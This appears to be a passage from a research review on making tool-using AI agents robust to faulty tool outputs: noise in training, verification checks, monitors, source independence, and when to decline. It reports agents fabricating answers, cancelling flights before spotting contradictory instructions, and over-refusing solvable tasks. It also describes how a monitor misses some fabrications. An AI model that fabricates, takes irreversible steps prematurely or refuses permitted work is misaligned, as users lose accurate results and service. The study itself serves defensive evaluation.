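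The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) combines deterministic checks with saved model outputs. Ordinary software first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its schema. If the call is valid, a model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses writes an output, which the system saves for reuse. Saving the output makes it repeatable, but doesn't make an invented hotel price accurate. An agent can therefore learn from the simulator how to call a hotel service, but can't rely on what the simulator returns about hotels.

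Simulated or static data may be a poor substitute for the live web when training research agents. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter agents trained on such data consistently did worse than those trained with live search. The agents came from several separate projects, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

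Agents trained only with tools that always work also get little practice in recovering from faults. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added failed, incomplete, misleading and needlessly long tool outputs to training, along with unclear or inconsistent user requests. At most half of the attempts at each task contained such noise, and they increased the amount only once the model coped with the current level. They calculated rewards separately for clean and noisy attempts, which avoids penalising an attempt for a fault that the others never faced.

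The table shows how often Qwen3 8B completed simulated food-delivery tasks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| No noise | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.5% | 22.3% |

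The right amount of noise clearly helped on noisy tasks, but noise in every attempt was worse than none. The gain on clean tasks was small, though it appeared in all six areas tested and for a larger model. Because the researchers added tool faults and confusing requests together, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the faults.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also found that too many faults do harm. The researchers made random tool calls fail with an error message while training a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips. Failure rates up to 5% had little effect on the model's later success with working tools, but a 10% rate lowered it significantly.

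The 10% fault rate applies to each call, so over long runs it can affect more attempts than noise added to half of them. In a run with 20 calls, the chance of no faults is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, compared with 36% at a 5% rate. At the 10% rate, the model may therefore have had too few clean runs to learn the task. The researchers tested it only with working tools, so their results don't show whether it learned to recover from faults.

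Some of this learning may carry over to new kinds of fault. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered tool information but no failures during a run. The training still closed about 27% of the gap between the model's performance with and without such failures, perhaps because the model had learned to keep trying.

A simulated fault also has to leave the environment in the right state. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a call that returns a failure message never runs. If it did, an agent might learn to repeat a payment that had already gone through. A call with a silent fault runs normally before the program alters its output. Developers can choose the faults with a fixed seed, so an agent that repeats the same calls gets the same faults.

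## Checking an observation before relying on it

An observation can be well-formed and repeatable but still false. For example, the shop's sales tool always reports October revenue as €60,114.50 but leaves out €2,300 in refunds. An agent can run four kinds of check on such a result, or it can choose not to rely on it.

| Response | For the October revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from raw data | Add up the individual sales and refunds | Misses errors in the records themselves |
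| Ask an independent source | Compare the total with the bank's payment records | Misses errors that both sources share |
| Test an invariant, a rule that correct data always satisfy | Check that the daily totals add up to the monthly one | Misses errors that leave the rule intact, such as refunds missing from every day |
| Run a known-answer case | Try the tool on a test month with a €100 sale and a €20 refund, which should give €80 | Misses faults that the test case doesn't trigger |
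| Decline to answer | Tell the user that the total is unconfirmed | Withholds the total even when it is right |

A check has to target the part that may be wrong. In one ToxicBench task, the altered result attached a correct value to the control group instead of the treatment group. Checking whether the value was plausible would not have caught the error, but an agent that went back to the rows found the right group. An agent can also check an average order value of €48.48 by requesting the total and the number of orders separately. This would expose an error in the averaging but not the missing refunds, which also distort the total.

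Testing a tool on cases with known answers mainly rules out frequent faults. A tool that is wrong for 5% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing all ten of ten randomly chosen cases.

### The four-stage check in RetryRealistic

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that combined ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of their agents. Once an error message had appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice up to five times, for example to stop repeating a hopeless call. When the agent submitted a final answer, the monitor applied up to four stages:

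1. **Values found in tool outputs.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **A restated result.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
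4. **A changed question.** A model checks whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task.

The check recomputes values before rejecting an answer because they are missing from the tool outputs, since a correct sum may not appear in any of them. Each rejection includes advice, and the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection needn't be final.

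| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the changed-question stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| No monitor, but an instruction never to invent data | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |

The instruction reduced fabrication almost as much as the monitor without its changed-question stage, and it added almost no overhead. But it only led agents to admit failure more often, while the monitor also helped them find the right answer. The weaker agents gained most. Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 points and its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points.

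The full monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Most of these calls were for supervision during the run, since checking the final answer takes at most one call.

An earlier version asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated, although the model had no way to verify it. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. In the current version, code does the checking that code can do, and the prompt for the changed-question stage tells the model not to judge the numbers. The code also rejected some correct answers, because the recomputation stage misread what the task asked for, such as a total converted into another currency.

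The monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, because it started work only after a visible error. Comparing an answer with tool outputs can show that the agent reported them faithfully, but it can't catch a false value that the tool itself returned. The wrong total of $32,000 in the earlier example was the sum of the rows the agent received, so it would pass both the search for values and the recomputation. The October revenue without refunds would pass for the same reason.

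The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. The monitor gave agents advice from a stronger model and a chance to revise, and no comparison group got another attempt without the monitor.

### Why a plain second attempt is the right control

Tao and Yin included that comparison in ToxicBench. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks with one attempt or with three kinds of second attempt, and always used the second answer:

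- A plain second attempt started again from the question, without seeing the first answer.
- A verification instruction gave the agent its first answer as an untrusted claim and told it to check the source data.
- A general checklist added reminders about units, filters, denominators, labels and dates to both attempts.

Every attempt was limited to ten steps and 3,072 output tokens per model request. The table shows the results when the program altered only one observation. A scoring program judged all 118 tasks, and two people judged a separate sample of 20.

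| Method | Success on 118 tasks | Success on 20 tasks judged by people | Average time on the 118 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89% | 80% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification instruction | 90% | 100% | 34 seconds |
| General checklist | 97% | 95% | 40 seconds |

In Tao and Yin's experiment, success rose from 89% with a single attempt to 97% with the checklist, but neither instruction to verify did better than a plain second attempt. After the first altered observation, every later one was correct, so a second attempt could find the right data whatever its instructions. Rerunning a flaky test can help for the same reason. To show that an instruction to verify adds anything, an experiment has to compare it with a plain second attempt. Without that comparison, Tao and Yin might have credited the checklist with the improvement.

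The verification instruction probably wasn't as harmful as its 90% score suggests. On the 20 tasks that people judged, the scoring program scored it at only 80%, although all 20 answers were correct. General instructions to check helped only modestly in *DRNoise* and had no measurable effect in Kraishan's trials.

A second attempt is less reliable when later observations may be wrong too. In a test on 16 tasks, Tao and Yin let the program alter one observation in each attempt instead of one in total. The number of correct answers fell from 16 to 15 with a plain second attempt, from 14 to 13 with the verification instruction and from 16 to 13 with the checklist. These drops could be due to chance. When alterations could recur throughout a run, human judges accepted eight of ten answers after a plain second attempt and seven of ten with the checklist. An earlier sample of 20 tasks gave the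 same rates. These experiments didn't test a single attempt for comparison, so we can't tell how much a second attempt still helps in this setting.

The controlled experiment described earlier showed that the outcome depends mainly on whether the fresh data are correct, not on whether the agent retries or reviews. Tao and Yin point out that a check can draw on the same source as the first result even when it runs a new calculation instead of copying that result. None of the 133 tasks in their original collection offered a separate source.

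### What makes a second source independent

Suppose two sources each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If one copies the other, both are wrong in 10% of cases. An agent can observe only whether the two agree, so it needs the chance that they are wrong when they agree, which is about 1.2% if their errors are independent and 10% if one copies the other.

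| Relation between the sources | Both wrong | They agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| One copies the other half the time | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% |
| One always copies the other | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Independent sources disagree 18% of the time, and when they do, the agent can infer that one of them is wrong, but not which one. If one source is a perfect copy of the other, they never disagree, so comparing them can't reveal an error.

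News reports that agree may be copies of one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. They then showed language models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three reprinted one wire story did not significantly change phi4's acceptance rate. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also rejected the true ones. It apparently treated the note as a warning instead of counting the reports as one source.

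Removing the copies before the model sees them works better. On real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted more than half of the copied lies when it saw every report, but only 9% when it saw one report from each group of copies. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Rewording makes copies harder to find. Comparing the articles' wording missed all 200 that a language model had rewritten. Comparing their names and numbers caught most of those, but recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source.

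*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that store what they read, under which two claims count as independent only if they share no original source. Applying the rule requires a record of each claim's origins, which a search snippet seldom includes.

A second language model isn't a fully independent check either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

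Raw data can expose an error that most tools share. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, used four programs that classify network traffic and made some of them return the same wrong label. When three of the four were wrong, a majority vote always failed. A rule that also compared the raw traffic with labelled examples was right in 80 to 83% of cases. But when Zhang put errors into the labelled examples, the rule sometimes overruled four correct programs. With those errors present and at most one program faulty, counting the comparison as one more vote worked better. The weight given to a check should depend on how reliable it is compared with the tools, and developers can measure the reliability of both on cases with known answers.

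### When to decline

Sometimes the evidence still conflicts after every affordable check, or no check is available. Let H be the harm of a wrong answer and D the cost of giving none. Answering is then better only if

P(wrong) × H < D

If a wrong answer costs €500 and giving no answer costs €20, the agent should answer only when the chance of error is below 4%. In the example above, agreement between independent sources would meet this standard, but agreement between copies wouldn't.

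Sinha and colleagues also recommend a threshold based on risk and cost, and propose two measures of how well an agent refuses tasks. Precision is the share of its refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of impossible tasks that it refused. An agent that refuses everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single respect, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models did worst on conflicting evidence, averaging 28%. In one such task, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024 while an official registry gave 2025, and the agent was supposed to stop and point out the conflict.

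Among tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. Seven models pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after they had cancelled a flight, so agents should check before taking any step they can't undo.

An agent that declines too readily also fails tasks it could have completed. Tao and Yin tried a policy of refusing whenever two attempts disagreed. On 20 numerical tasks with unaltered data, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 90% and 95% for two policies that ran extra checks on only some tasks. In Zhang's study, Llama 3.1 8B declined 63% of cases in which the unaltered programs disagreed, although simple rules resolved at least 99% of them correctly.

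### When a check is worth its cost

A check can prevent harm, but it also takes time and money and sometimes raises a false alarm. Let

- p be the chance that the observation is wrong
- c be the chance that the check catches a wrong observation
- f be the chance that it flags a correct one
- H be the harm avoided by catching an error
- F be the cost of a false alarm
- K be the cost of running the check.

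Without the check, the expected harm is pH. With it, the expected cost is K for the check, p(1 − c)H for the errors it misses and (1 − p)fF for the false alarms. The check is worthwhile if this total is less than pH, which simplifies to

K < pcH − (1 − p)fF

The table applies this rule with a harm of €100 per error and a cost of €10 per false alarm.

| Case | p | c | f | Check is worthwhile if it costs less than |
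|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 80% | 10% | €3.05 |
| Errors are rarer | **1%** | 80% | 10% | never, even if free |
| The check shares the tool's fault | 5% | **20%** | 10% | €0.05 |
| The check catches less but raises no false alarms | 5% | **50%** | **0%** | €2.50 |

When only 1% of observations are wrong, false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 12 to one. For this reason, *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that check citations, concludes that checking with a language model is worthwhile only where errors are common or a person reviews the alarms. Checking with a language model also cost about a hundred times as much as checking with fixed rules.

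Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule from a mathematical model without false alarms. The model includes a check that relies on the same failing tool as the work it is checking, the problem in the table's third case. In the model, checking inputs can't remove every error, since an agent can still make new mistakes with correct data. They tested the model only in simulations, without language-model agents.

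Quick checks that raise no false alarms should usually come first. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks an agent's shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from its check of the commands' options. Its checks of syntax and program names raised none and caught half of the errors.

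As with large test suites, false alarms add up when an agent's work must pass many checks. If each of ten independent checks rejects correct work 10% of the time, correct work passes all ten only 35% of the time.

An agent can make fewer checks by choosing the right moment for them. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that checked its steps only while finishing a task checked 4% of them and solved 76.6% of tasks, at 1.29 times the cost of running without checks. An agent that made a check every five steps checked 21% of its steps and solved 75.0% of tasks. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the extra checks brought no visible benefit.

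To use the rule, a developer can estimate c and f by running the check on correct results and on results with planted errors. Catching an error doesn't always lead to the right answer, so H should count only the harm that the agent can actually avoid. The chance of error, p, is usually the hardest to estimate, because experiments with planted faults don't measure it. But a rough estimate may be enough. Rearranging the rule gives the error rate above which a check is worthwhile:

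p > (K + fF) / (cH + fF)

In the starting case, a check that costs €0.50 is worthwhile if more than about 1.9% of observations are wrong. A developer who expects an error rate of 5 to 10% can therefore use the check without knowing the exact rate.
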